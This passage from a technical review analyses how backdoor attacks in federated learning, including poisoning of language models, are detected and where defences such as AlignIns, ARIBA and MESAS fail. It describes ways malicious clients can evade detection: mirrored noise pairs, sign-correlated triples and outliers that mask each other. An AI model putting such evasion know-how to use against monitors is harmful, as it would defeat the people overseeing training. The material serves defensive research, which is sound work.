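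So far the server has known both distributions. In practice it knows neither, and honest clients have different distributions because their data differ. *Optimal Sparsity Testing in Linear regression Model* (2019) includes a proof of a classical lemma that extends the bound to this case. The lemma limits how well a test can do in the worst case, and it allows any weighted mixture of honest distributions to replace $P_0$ and any mixture of malicious ones to replace $P_1$. If the mean of the statistic ranges from −1 to 1 among honest clients, some honest client may have a mean of 0.5, exactly like the malicious client. The worst-case errors then add up to at least 1, however many rounds the server waits. To be detectable in this sense, an attack has to differ from every kind of honest client, not just from the average one.

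### Updates that are ordinary only when taken alone

Write each honest update as $\mu+\varepsilon_i$, a common part plus independent normal noise. Now let two malicious clients send

$$\Delta_A=\mu+\varepsilon \qquad\qquad \Delta_B=\mu-\varepsilon$$

A normal distribution is symmetric, so $-\varepsilon$ has the same distribution as $\varepsilon$. Each of these updates therefore has exactly the distribution of an honest one, and no statistic of a single update can distinguish it from an honest one, whether that statistic is length, kurtosis, the number of positive values or a singular value.

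Similarity detects the pair, although every statistic computed on a single update misses it. The pair's noise terms have a cosine of −1, while those of two honest clients in a model with 270,000 parameters have a cosine within about 0.002 of 0. Independent clients have zero probability of producing exactly opposite noise, so the total variation distance for the pair is 1.

However, the server can miss the malicious pair if it compares the raw updates. If $\mu$ and the noise have the same length, two honest updates have a cosine of about 0.5 and the malicious pair has a cosine of 0, which would not stand out when clients have different data. If the server first subtracts the mean of the ten updates it received, the malicious pair has a cosine of about −0.85 and an honest pair about −0.14, a difference that is easy to see.

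Even then, the usual defences might miss the evidence in the table of inner products. FoolsGold checks for clients that are too similar, but these two are too different. Krum sums only the distances from an update to its nearest neighbours, which leaves out the one abnormal distance.

With three malicious clients, even that evidence can disappear. Suppose that, for every parameter, two of them have independent normal noise. The third draws the size of its noise in the usual way, but gives it a sign equal to the product of the other two signs. Each update looks honest on its own, and any two are independent. If the server subtracts $\mu$ from every update, the entire table of inner products has the same distribution as for honest clients, so no similarity rule can detect the group.

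But multiplying the three signs gives a positive result for every parameter, compared with half of the parameters for three honest clients. The example is artificial, but it shows that a server may need statistics that involve several clients at once. Ten clients form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three to check, and 100 clients form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

### When everything the server receives looks honest

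If an attack leaves the joint distribution of all updates, over all rounds, exactly as honest clients would have produced it, the server cannot detect the attack from the updates. But the attacker gains little, because the server calculates the global model from those updates, so the model has the distribution that honest training would give it. A trigger that the attacker fixed in advance works no more often than it would have without the attack.

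The same argument shows that when the match is imperfect, with a total variation distance of $\epsilon$, the expected attack success rate can rise by at most $\epsilon$. An attack that raises this rate from 2% to 95% must therefore have a distance of at least 0.93 over the whole of training, even if it looks ordinary in every single round.

This difference does not give the server a usable test. One way to exploit it is to try the trigger on the global model, but the server does not know the trigger. It has to consider many possible triggers, and the mixture of the corresponding attacks may be much closer to honest training than any one of them.

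In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove that something like this can happen when one party trains the whole model. Their models begin with a frozen layer of random numbers that compresses an input of $n$ numbers into $m$. The malicious trainer generates this layer so that it knows a secret pattern, which it can add to any input to make a very different input with almost the same output. Even with every weight visible, the total variation distance from an honest model is only of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to logarithmic factors.

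Honestly trained models of this kind also contain such patterns, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find one efficiently. The malicious trainer's only advantage is that it already knows one. The proof does not cover a federated client, which is in a weaker position because it receives a model whose first layer already exists and has to send back an update.

### Differences that take too long to find

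The computational sense of indistinguishability is weaker. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one. In their black-box version, the detector can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, while in the white-box version it receives the complete model. The distributions of backdoored and honestly trained models may be far apart in total variation, as long as no polynomial-time algorithm can detect the difference.

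"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" constructs white-box undetectable backdoors for certain neural networks with one hidden layer. The malicious trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with its random numbers. The proofs rely on the assumption that certain problems are computationally hard, such as finding a planted clique (a hidden group of fully connected points in a random graph). If these assumptions hold, no moment, distributional test or spectral statistic that a server could calculate in practice would expose the backdoor.

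Most malicious clients in the experiments instead train on poisoned data. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because spectral defences against it exist.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit on the attacker. If the rule that decides which inputs are triggers enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples, then the training procedure is a method for learning that rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could recover it by running the same procedure.

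Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the rule was as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem.

The result is about reconstructing the trigger rule, though, not detecting that a backdoor exists. In its setting, the defender also has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which a federated server normally lacks, and attackers who edit the model's parameters directly are excluded.

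### Hardness results for finished models

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) presents one theorem and two propositions to support the view that backdoors in federated learning are easy to insert and hard to detect. It studies edge-case backdoors, whose triggers are rare but natural inputs. In one example, the backdoored model labels photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks.

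Their theorem links backdoors to adversarial examples, which are inputs that a model misclassifies after a small change. Assume a fully connected network in which a change of size at most $\varepsilon$ to each chosen input makes the model give the attacker's output. The theorem states that someone can instead change the weights of one layer so that the model misclassifies the original inputs and treats all the other data as before. The required change in the weights has a size of at most

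$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho}$$

where $|D_{\text{edge}}|$ is the number of chosen inputs and $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of that layer's activations on all the data. The proof writes the two requirements as linear equations for the new weights and takes the smallest solution.

The theorem assumes that the activations of different data points are linearly independent, so that the equations have a solution. This requires the layer to have at least as many neurons as there are data points, which is 50,000 for the CIFAR-10 training images. The bound is also weak if $\rho$ is very small. With 100 chosen inputs and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound on the change is 1 when $\rho=1$ but 100 when $\rho=0.01$. Finally, the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. It doesn't show whether a client can move the global model to those weights through averaging,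 or what its updates would look like along the way.

In their first proposition, Wang and colleagues consider a defender who has a trained network $f$ and a function $g$ that returns the correct answer for every input. They prove that deciding whether $f$ and $g$ agree on all inputs whose values lie between 0 and 1 is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for every case would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method.

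The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a given logical formula. For any formula, it builds a network that returns 0 on every input unless the formula has a solution, so checking whether the network equals the zero function also decides whether a solution exists. Under this definition, any disagreement with $g$ counts as a backdoor, even an ordinary classification error.

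The second proposition concerns methods that search for a backdoor by following gradients. It takes inputs with $n$ values spread uniformly between 0 and 1 and compares two networks with a single neuron each:

$$f(x)=\max(\bar x-1,\,0) \qquad\qquad g(x)=\max(\bar x-\tfrac12,\,0)$$

where $\bar x$ is the average of the input's values. The networks differ only where $\bar x$ exceeds one half. Wang and colleagues claim that this region is exponentially small, but the average of uniform values is itself one half, so the region contains half of all inputs.

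The argument works with a higher threshold. If $g$ uses ¾ instead of ½, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that a random input falls in the region by $e^{-n/8}$. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, this is about $e^{-384}$. Outside the region, both networks return 0 and have a gradient of 0, so a search that starts from a random input gets no useful information.

But a server that reads the parameters would distinguish the networks immediately, because one has the constant 1 where the other has ¾. The proposition limits searches over inputs, so it does not apply to statistics of updates.

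A similar gap limits what the NP-hardness result means for detection. The result implies that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can check every possible network correctly. A simple statistic could still catch every attack used in practice, because worst-case hardness requires only that some networks are hard to check. The server's task is also easier than the one in the proposition. It has to find which clients behave differently, not prove that the model is correct on all inputs, and it can use each client's update as well as the finished model.

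Experiments by Wang and colleagues show how much the trace depends on the client's training method. When malicious clients simply trained on a mixture of ordinary and edge-case data, their updates tended to be long, and both Krum and Multi-Krum largely stopped the attack on CIFAR-10. In tweet sentiment classification, the same kind of attack got past Multi-Krum but not Krum. When the clients also limited the length of their updates, with limits tuned to the defence, the attack got past all five defences tested.

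Both versions of the attack used the same edge-case inputs and false labels, so how hard the backdoor is to find in the finished model cannot explain the difference. The defences were Krum, Multi-Krum, a limit on update length, a geometric median and added noise. None of them examines how the parameter values are distributed within an update, and the length-limited attack may still have left a trace there.

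## The shape of a single update: moments, signs and extreme values

An update is a list of numbers, so a server can describe it with summary statistics, such as how lopsided the values are or how much of the change a few values carry. These statistics contain information that the inner products between updates lack, because rotating all the updates together preserves the inner products but usually changes the statistics. Reordering the parameters does not change the statistics, so the server has to calculate them separately for each part of the model to learn where a change lies.

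### The formulas, and why a backdoor might change them

Let $x_1,\dots,x_d$ be the values in one update and $\mu$ their mean. The variance, skewness and kurtosis are

$$\sigma^2=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}(x_j-\mu)^2 \qquad \mathrm{skew}=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(\frac{x_j-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3 \qquad \mathrm{kurt}=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(\frac{x_j-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

A normal distribution has skewness 0 and kurtosis 3. Some software subtracts 3 and reports the "excess" kurtosis. The kurtosis of $d$ values is at least 1 and less than $d$.

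Three simpler quantities need no powers. They are the share of positive values, the extremes, and the ratio of the largest entry to the norm:

$$s=\frac{\#\{j:x_j>0\}}{d} \qquad\qquad \min_j x_j,\ \ \max_j x_j \qquad\qquad r=\frac{\max_j|x_j|}{\|x\|}$$

The ratio $r$ is 1 if the client changed a single parameter and $1/\sqrt d$ if it changed all of them by the same amount.

A malicious client has two tasks to learn, so its model may move further than an honest client's, and some attackers also scale up the resulting update. Both increase the variance of the update's coordinates. But an update $x$ with $d$ coordinates, mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ satisfies $\|x\|^2=d(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$, so when the mean is close to zero, the variance adds little information beyond the update's length.

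Skewness may change because the mislabelled examples all push the model towards the same output. Because a trigger is a narrow feature, linking it to that output may take large changes in a few parameters, which would raise the kurtosis, the extremes and $r$. The signs change wherever the backdoor requires a parameter to move in the opposite direction from the one ordinary data push it in.

None of this is certain to happen. A backdoor can be spread over many parameters, and an honest client that holds the only photographs of ambulances also has a narrow feature to learn.

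### Three updates with the same cosine

In a model with 10,000 parameters, a reference update of 0.01 for every parameter has length 1. Three clients each send an update with a length of about 1 and a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the reference.

The "spread" and "spike" updates both start from 0.008 everywhere. The spread update then adds 0.006 to half the parameters and subtracts it from the other half. The spike update instead puts the same amount of change into one parameter, which rises by 0.6. The "flipped" update keeps the reference's 0.01 but reverses the sign of every tenth parameter.

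| | Spread | Spike | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 5,000 at 0.014, 5,000 at 0.002 | 9,999 at 0.008, one at 0.608 | 9,000 at 0.010, 1,000 at −0.010 |
| Length | 1.000 | 1.005 | 1.000 |
| Cosine with the reference | 0.800 | 0.802 | 0.800 |
| Mean | 0.00800 | 0.00806 | 0.00800 |
| Variance | 0.000036 | 0.000036 | 0.000036 |
| Skewness | 0 | 100 | −2.7 |
| Kurtosis | 1 | 9,998 | 8.1 |
| Share of positive values | 100% | 100% | 90% |
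| Largest entry divided by length | 0.014 | 0.605 | 0.010 |

The means and variances agree because the updates have the same length and the same cosine with the reference. The reference has the same value in every coordinate, so an update's inner product with it is proportional to the update's mean. With a length of 1 and a cosine of 0.8, the mean must be 0.008 and the variance must be $0.0001-0.008^2=0.000036$.

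Kurtosis separates all three updates, with values ranging from the lowest possible to the highest possible for 10,000 numbers. The share of positive values is the same for the spread and spike updates, although the two are very different. The ratio of the largest entry to the update's length distinguishes the spike update but barely separates the other two. The values in the table do not identify which client is malicious.

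Real changes are less extreme. In the ResNet-18 example from the section on pairwise similarity, a malicious client changed 1,000 of 11 million parameters by an extra 0.01, which lowered the cosine similarity only from 0.500 to 0.498. If the honest changes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.001, this raises the kurtosis from 3 to 3.9. If all 1,000 parameters are in one layer of 100,000, that layer's kurtosis rises from 3 to 27.

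### Heavy tails in honest updates

Layers differ in how far they move during training, and mixing them produces heavy tails without any attack. Suppose the changes in every layer are exactly normal, but 1% of the parameters belong to a layer whose changes are ten times as large as elsewhere. Each layer has a kurtosis of 3. The whole update has a kurtosis of

$$3\times\frac{0.99+0.01\times10^4}{(0.99+0.01\times10^2)^2}\approx 76.5$$

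For another honest client whose changes in that layer are eight times as large, the result is about 47. A server that pooled all the parameters might mistake this gap for a difference in tails, even though one client has only trained one layer a little harder. The server should therefore calculate these statistics separately for each layer.

### Millions of parameters, ten clients

For $d$ = 11 million independent normal values, the sample kurtosis would have a standard deviation of only about $\sqrt{24/d}\approx0.0015$. A rise from 3 to 3.9 would then be about 600 standard deviations, which a server could easily detect.

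But the parameters of an update are not independent, since the same images and the same training steps produced all of them. If the signs of any two of 270,000 parameters have a correlation of only 0.001, the share of positive values has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points for independent signs. Adding more parameters hardly reduces the standard deviation for correlated signs.

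The useful comparison is between clients, and there may be only ten of them. If ten honest clients are interchangeable, each has a one in ten chance of having the highest kurtosis, so having the highest is weak evidence of a backdoor. The size of the gap between that client and the rest adds some evidence, but judging it requires an estimate of how much honest clients vary, and the server has only nine or ten values from which to make that estimate.

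Calculating more statistics creates more opportunities for false alarms. Five statistics in each of 60 layers give 300 rankings, and each of ten honest clients would come first in about 30 of them.

### Signs compared with a majority vote

The share of positive values discards most of the information in the signs. A client that flips equal numbers of positive and negative values does not change the share. AlignIns, the defence in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025), compares signs parameter by parameter instead. It appeared among the 2026 baselines above.

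For each parameter $j$, the server takes a vote over all clients' signs and calls the winner $p_j$. It then picks out the set $T_i$ of the $k$ parameters that client $i$ changed most, by default 30% of the model, and calculates how many of them agree with the vote:

$$\rho_i=1-\frac{\#\{j\in T_i:\ \mathrm{sgn}(\Delta_{ij})\neq p_j\}}{k}$$

If 600 of a client's 3,000 largest changes have the opposite sign to the majority, $\rho_i$ is 0.8. Xu and colleagues leave out the smaller changes because the signs of many unimportant parameters would outweigh those of the important ones.

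AlignIns also measures the cosine between each update and the current global model. The server accepts only clients that lie within one standard deviation of the median on both quantities. It then shortens any accepted update that is longer than the median length.

A limit of one standard deviation is strict. If both quantities were normal and independent, 53% of honest clients would fail at least one of the two checks. This fits the 2026 baselines, where AlignIns rejected more than half of the honest updates.

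Loosening the limit can let malicious clients through, because their own values inflate the standard deviation that the server uses to judge them. Suppose 16 of 20 clients share one value and four malicious clients share another. Each malicious client is then 2.5 standard deviations from the median, however far apart the two values are, so a limit of 3 would accept all four. The robust z-score, which uses the median absolute deviation instead, does not have this upper bound.

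Xu and colleagues tested AlignIns on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, four of them malicious. Averaged over three attacks at two poisoning rates, the attack success rate fell from 61.68% to 2.21% on IID data and from 53.57% to 1.77% on non-IID data. These rates are close to the 2.06% and 1.78% achieved by a perfect filter, which removed exactly the malicious updates. Without an attack, AlignIns had slightly lower main-task accuracy on non-IID data than plain averaging (83.77% compared with 85.05%).

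How much of this comes from the signs is a separate question. Xu and colleagues tested the parts separately against an attack with a fixed pixel trigger, and the table gives the attack success rates in percent.

| | IID data | Non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.61 | 86.33 |
| Sign alignment alone | 2.88 | 94.07 |
| Cosine with the global model alone | 3.82 | 77.58 |
| Both | 2.04 | 47.04 |
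| Both, with long updates shortened | 2.44 | 1.70 |

Sign alignment alone was enough when clients held similar data, but on non-IID data it did worse than no defence. The largest improvement on non-IID data came from shortening long updates, which does not use signs. The table has no result for shortening without the two checks, so it does not show how much the checks contributed to the final 1.70%.

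The evidence for using only the largest 30% of changes is mixed too. With both checks and no shortening, the attack's success rate on non-IID data was 47.04% for the top 30%, 77.93% for the top 50% and 61.83% for the top 70%. If the benefit came from leaving out unimportant parameters, the rate should have been lower for the top 50% than for the top 70%.

The full system also failed against the attacks in the 2026 baselines.

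### Ten biases in the last layer

A classifier's last layer adds a number, called a bias, to each class's score. In ordinary gradient descent, one training example changes the bias of class $k$ in proportion to $y_k-p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability the model gives that class, and $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Both the $y_k$ and the $p_k$ add up to 1, so the bias changes add up to zero. Their mean is therefore always zero, so a server can learn nothing from it and has to look at their shape.

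The shape depends on the attack. If a client relabels dogs as horses, the horse bias rises, the dog bias falls by about as much, and the other eight biases hardly change. These ten values have a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 5, so an attack with one source class may not show up in the skewness, even though the largest and smallest values stand out. If the client relabels images from all other classes as horses, one bias rises and nine fall a little. The skewness is then 2.7, the highest possible for ten values.

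*Efficient Backdoor Defense for Federated Learning with Partial Model Inspection*, by Wilkerson, Lama and colleagues, uses the minimum, maximum, standard deviation and skewness of these biases. They trained an image classifier with 536,768 weights and 842 biases, and found that the last ten biases clearly separated malicious clients from honest ones when the data were IID. One of their attacks relabelled dogs as horses.

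Their rule accepts a client if its minimum is above the 75th percentile of all clients' minima, its maximum is below the median maximum, and either its standard deviation or its skewness is below the median. Only about a quarter of clients can meet the condition on the minimum. With ten clients, that is at most three, so if one client is malicious, the server rejects at least six of the nine honest updates.

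Wilkerson and colleagues acknowledge that the rule excludes honest clients but do not report a false positive rate. Main-task accuracy fell from 79.5% to 73.7% for that classifier and from 85.1% to 77.9% for a larger one. The attack success rate fell from 91.0% to 8.3% for the smaller classifier and from 43.2% to 12.4% for the larger one.

These figures don't isolate the effect of skewness. A client with high skewness still passes if its standard deviation is low, and Wilkerson and colleagues did not test the rule without skewness.

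Non-IID data make the biases much harder to interpret, because an honest client with many horse images and few dog images changes them just as the attack does. On handwritten digits from 3,383 clients, with 33 participating per round, the attack success rate was 0.84% with 10% malicious clients and 98.7% with 30%. The rule favors clients whose biases change least, and these may include a malicious client when honest clients' biases change a lot.

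Combining the rule with another defence, RLR, gave an attack success rate of 1.5% at the higher share. RLR reverses the server's step for parameters where too few clients agree on the sign. RLR alone had failed, with an attack success rate of 99.89%.

### Statistics of whole layers and of small pieces

A large language model has far more parameters than these image classifiers, so a short summary of each layer is attractive. Berns, Akai and colleagues tested this idea in *Layer-Wise Weight Statistics for Node Classification and Defense* on DistilBERT, a small language model with six Transformer layers. For each layer, they computed the minimum, maximum, mean, median, standard deviation, two quartiles and the number of outliers, but not skewness or kurtosis.

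The outlier count comes closest to a measure of the tails, but it can fall as the tails get heavier. Berns and colleagues count every weight more than one standard deviation from the layer's mean. That is 32% of the weights in a normal distribution but only 24% in a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails and a kurtosis of 6, because a few large values increase the standard deviation. The spike update above has one outlier by this count.

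The experiment included ten training sessions with honest clients and ten in which one of ten clients had wrong labels on 10% of its film reviews. Machine-learning classifiers told the two kinds of session apart with 93% to 98% accuracy using the layer statistics, and with 69% to 82% accuracy using a single raw weight from each layer, a very weak baseline.

These results are limited as evidence about detecting backdoors because the labels recorded only whether a session included a bad client, not which client it was, and the bad client's data had no trigger. Splitting twenty sessions four to one leaves four for testing, and no classifier can score 93% or 98% on four cases, so the test cases must have been smaller units, such as individual clients or rounds. Unless Berns and colleagues kept each session entirely in the training set or the test set, a classifier could score well by recognising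 sessions from training. They leave non-IID data to future work.

An older defence, ARIBA, divides an update into much smaller pieces. Mi, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection*, take one convolutional layer from the middle of an image classifier and split it into its kernels, the small grids of weights that each detect a local pattern. Using a single layer avoids the problem of mixed scales. The server subtracts the average update and treats each kernel's change as a vector $M$. It then measures how far $M$ lies from the mean $\bar M$ of all kernels from all clients:

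$$D=\sqrt{(M-\bar M)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(M-\bar M)}$$

This is the Mahalanobis distance. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the values within a kernel vary together, so a deviation counts more in directions where kernels rarely differ. The server marks the most distant kernels as outliers, counts each client's outliers and rejects the clients with the most.

Mi and colleagues call the outlying pieces "distributionally skewed", but the method uses only means and covariances. It does not compute a third moment, so it does not use higher-order statistics in the strict sense.

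With 50 clients, five of them malicious, the server assumed that ten might be malicious and so rejected ten. For each of three kinds of backdoor, those ten included all five malicious clients. On 30 test images per backdoor, the attack success rate fell from 90% to 13%, from 83% to 0% and from 67% to 23%. Because the server always rejects ten clients in this setting, it rejects at least five of the 45 honest ones, and it would reject ten honest clients if none were malicious.

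The test was easy because the malicious clients waited until the model had nearly converged, when honest updates are small, and then multiplied their own updates by ten. Mi and colleagues note that checking the length of the updates also identifies these basic attacks. When they reduced the multiplier, ARIBA missed some malicious clients at the lowest values, although the backdoor was also weak at those values.

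Mi and colleagues define the server's confidence as the share of marked kernels that belong to malicious clients, but the values they report, 0.79 to 0.95, are too high for that definition. With these settings, the server marks as many kernels as ten clients have, and the malicious clients have only half that many, so the share cannot exceed 0.5. Mi and colleagues must have calculated confidence in some other way.

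### Kurtosis of activations

Kurtosis can also describe how a model behaves. Pan and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, measure the kurtosis of activations (the outputs of a model's neurons) rather than of the update. Their setting has no central server. Participants average their neighbours' models, and a few participants inspect those models before averaging them.

An inspecting participant feeds 16 ordinary inputs into a neighbour's model and records the activations $z_1,\dots,z_d$ of one late layer. For each input $n$ it calculates the kurtosis across the $d$ neurons, and then it averages over the $N=16$ inputs:

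$$\rho=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ \frac{\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}\big(z_k^{(n)}-\mu^{(n)}\big)^4}{\big(\sigma^{(n)}\big)^4}$$

Here $\mu^{(n)}$ and $\sigma^{(n)}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the activations for that input.

The argument for this statistic assumes a trigger that changes the layer's input by only a small amount $\varepsilon$. Pan and Tang derive that at least one neuron's weight vector must have a length of order $1/\varepsilon$ for such a small change to alter the model's answer. A neuron with these large weights also reacts strongly to ordinary inputs, so the inspector doesn't need to know the trigger. The average fourth power of the neuron's activation is therefore at least of order $1/\varepsilon^4$, while an honest model's activations stay bounded.

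But the derivation is about raw fourth powers, and the statistic is standardised. If every activation doubles, the fourth powers rise by a factor of 16 and the kurtosis stays the same. The number of affected neurons also matters. Suppose a share $q$ of the neurons has the same large activation and the others are close to zero. The kurtosis is then about

$$\frac{1}{q(1-q)}-3$$

Suppose a backdoor changes some of a layer's 768 neurons by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged. The kurtosis of the update across neurons is 766 if it changes one neuron, and 3, the same as for a normal distribution, if it changes 21% of them. High kurtosis would therefore suggest a backdoor concentrated in a few neurons, but one spread across many could leave it unremarkable.

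Pan and Tang tested kurtosis only together with two other measurements, which examine the model's predictions on artificial inputs and its sensitivity to noise. In a network of 20 participants with a few highly connected hubs, 30% were malicious and four acted as inspectors. The attack success rate fell from 59.43% to 9.90% for a language model that classifies medical sentences, with a standard deviation of 7.59 points over three runs. For a traffic-sign classifier, it fell from 59.93% to 4.12%.

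The inspectors' positions had a large effect. When Pan and Tang chose inspectors at random instead of placing them at well-connected points, the same three measurements left success rates of 28.77% and 12.72%. No figure isolates the contribution of kurtosis. The method also needs real inputs for the task, which a participant has but a central server usually lacks.

### An ordinary-looking malicious client

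An experiment in *Coward* gives reason not to expect malicious clients to be outliers. It divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, one of them malicious, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3, and drew ten clients per round. The malicious client showed no abnormal "size or skewness". Size here means the number of images a client holds, and skewness means how unevenly they are divided among the classes, measured by the standard deviation of the class counts. Both describe a client's data rather than its update, and a server cannot observe either.

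The result is also expected, because a random division of the images usually gives any particular client a typical share. The experiment did not measure the skewness or kurtosis of updates, so the result is not evidence against using them for detection.

*Coward* found that the malicious client's update had a slightly small norm. It also examined the last layer's weights along the two directions in which the models differed most. The backdoored models lay in the middle of the range because honest clients with different data had moved in so many directions. Some honest clients stood out far more, and clients with larger and more variable update norms were misjudged more often.

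## Tests and distances between distributions

A statistic such as kurtosis gives the server one number per client, and the server must decide whether honest clients alone could have produced those numbers. MESAS uses four standard statistical tests for this. Other defences keep many numbers for each client and measure how far apart the clients' distributions are.

### Six metrics, for the model and for each layer

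MESAS calculates six metrics for each client. If $w_t$ is the global model, $w_i$ the client's local model and $\Delta_i=w_i-w_t$ its update, they are

$$\mathrm{EUCL}=\|\Delta_i\| \qquad \mathrm{COS}=1-\cos(w_i,w_t) \qquad \mathrm{COUNT}=\#\{j:\Delta_{ij}>0\}$$

$$\mathrm{VAR}=\mathrm{var}(w_i) \qquad \mathrm{MIN}=\min_{\Delta_{ij}\neq0}|\Delta_{ij}| \qquad \mathrm{MAX}=\max_j|\Delta_{ij}|$$

Krauß and Dmitrienko's formula for COS contains only the update, but their text describes the cosine distance between the local and global models. VAR is the variance of the local model's weights, not of the update. If those weights average close to zero, VAR is the model's squared length divided by the number of parameters. EUCL and VAR then determine COS, because the global model, the local model and the update form a triangle, and the lengths of its sides determine its angles. Krauß and Dmitrienko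 chose metrics that affect one another to make it hard for an attacker to match them all.

The server calculates the six metrics for the whole model and for each layer. For ResNet-18, if we count only the 18 layers it is named for, this makes 19 sets of six, or 114 numbers per client.

### Splitting the clients at the median

For each metric, the server finds the median of the clients' values. It treats this median as honest, because it assumes an honest majority. It then makes one list of the distances from the median to the values above it and another for the values below it. Twenty clients give two lists of ten, and MESAS applies four tests:

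- The t-test compares the means of the two lists, dividing their difference by its standard error.
- Levene's test compares how widely each list is spread.
- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks at the share of each list that lies below a given distance, and finds the distance at which these shares differ most.
- The three-sigma rule uses the original values and flags any that lie more than three standard deviations from their mean.

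The t-test, Levene's test and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test each return a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both lists came from the same distribution. A p-value below a chosen significance level counts as evidence of an attack.

These three tests check whether the clients' values are symmetric around the median. They do not measure whether an update is harmful. The t-test has an especially simple meaning when the number of clients is even. Let $U$ be the mean of the upper half of the values, $D$ the mean of the lower half, $m$ the median and $\bar x$ the overall mean. The difference between the mean distances is

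$$(U-m)-(m-D)=U+D-2m=2(\bar x-m)$$

so the test compares the mean of the clients' values with their median. This is a measure of skewness, but across clients, not across the parameters of one update.

MIN may well be skewed even when every client is honest, because the smallest of many independent changes roughly follows an exponential distribution, which has a long tail on one side. Putting the exact means and variances of an exponential distribution into the t-test for 20 clients gives $t\approx1.9$ and a p-value of about 0.07. The tests for asymmetry also miss malicious values that lie equally far above and below the honest ones, because the two lists then look alike.

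### One, two or nine malicious clients

An example with a single metric shows how the tests differ. Suppose there are always 20 clients in total, the honest clients' values are 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and so on, and the malicious clients' values are 1.50, 1.51 and so on. The table gives the p-values, the largest distance from the mean in standard deviations, and the lowest robust z-score of any malicious client. The p-values for Levene's test come from the common version, which measures deviations from each list's median.

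| Malicious clients | t-test | Levene | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Largest distance from the mean | Lowest malicious robust z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 9 | 0.0000004 | 0.36 | 0.0002 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

Nine malicious clients shift the mean far from the median, so the t-test detects them easily. One malicious client shifts the mean too little for the t-test to detect, but the three-sigma rule catches it. Two malicious clients pass all four tests, even though a wide gap separates them from the honest clients. The original version of Levene's test, which measures deviations from the mean, gives a p-value of 0.007 for two malicious clients. That would be significant only at the loosest of the three levels that MESAS uses.

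The three-sigma rule fails for two clients because, as with AlignIns, outliers inflate the standard deviation. Statisticians call this masking. Suppose a share $p$ of the clients has the value 1 and the rest have the value 0. The mean is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so each client in the group lies

$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

standard deviations from the mean. Moving the group further away does not help, because the standard deviation grows in proportion. Any variation within either group only lowers the group's average score. One client in 20 can reach 4.36, two can reach exactly 3, and nine can reach only 1.11. Nine of 20 clients can therefore never trip a three-sigma rule as a group, however extreme their values are.

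### Clustering and robust z-scores

MESAS uses clustering to deal with masking. If any test on a metric is significant, the server splits that metric's values into two groups by agglomerative clustering, which starts with each value in its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups. It marks the clients in the smaller group as malicious. After checking every metric, it removes all marked clients and repeats the process on the rest until no test is significant. The server can therefore catch different attacks from the same round in different passes. In the example with nine malicious clients, clustering splits the values at the wide gap between 1.10 and 1.50. The remaining 11 values are symmetric around their median, so the procedure stops.

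An inflated standard deviation does not affect clustering, but clustering always returns two groups, even when every client is honest, so MESAS runs the tests first. The drawback, shown in the two-client row of the table, is that clustering never runs if no test is significant.

A robust z-score avoids masking because a few outliers hardly move the median or the median absolute deviation (MAD). In the example, the MAD is 0.05 with one or two malicious clients, and those clients score at least 5.5, so a cut-off of 3 would catch them without a preliminary test.

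The score becomes less sensitive as the malicious share approaches one half. With nine malicious clients, the MAD rises to 0.09, nearly the whole range of the honest values, and the lowest malicious score falls to 3.0. If the malicious values started at 1.30 instead of 1.50, their scores would lie between 1.5 and 2.1, and a cut-off of 3 would miss them all. The t-test would still give a p-value of about 0.000006, and clustering would then separate the two groups. A server that does not know how many clients are malicious therefore has reason to use both methods.

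### How often honest clients trigger a test

A 5% significance level accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test. Six metrics and four tests make 24 opportunities. If they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in an attack-free round would be

$$1-0.95^{24}\approx 71\%$$

MESAS uses stricter significance levels, which depend on how the clients' data differ. The table shows the chance of a false alarm for 20 honest clients, assuming the three tests that return p-values are exact and independent. One column covers the 18 tests on the whole model, and the next adds the tests on 18 layers, for a total of 342. The last column gives the gap between the two lists required for a significant Kolmogorov–Smirnov result.

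| Client data | Significance level | Whole model only | With 18 layers | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 0.0001 | 0.2% | 3.4% | 1.0 |
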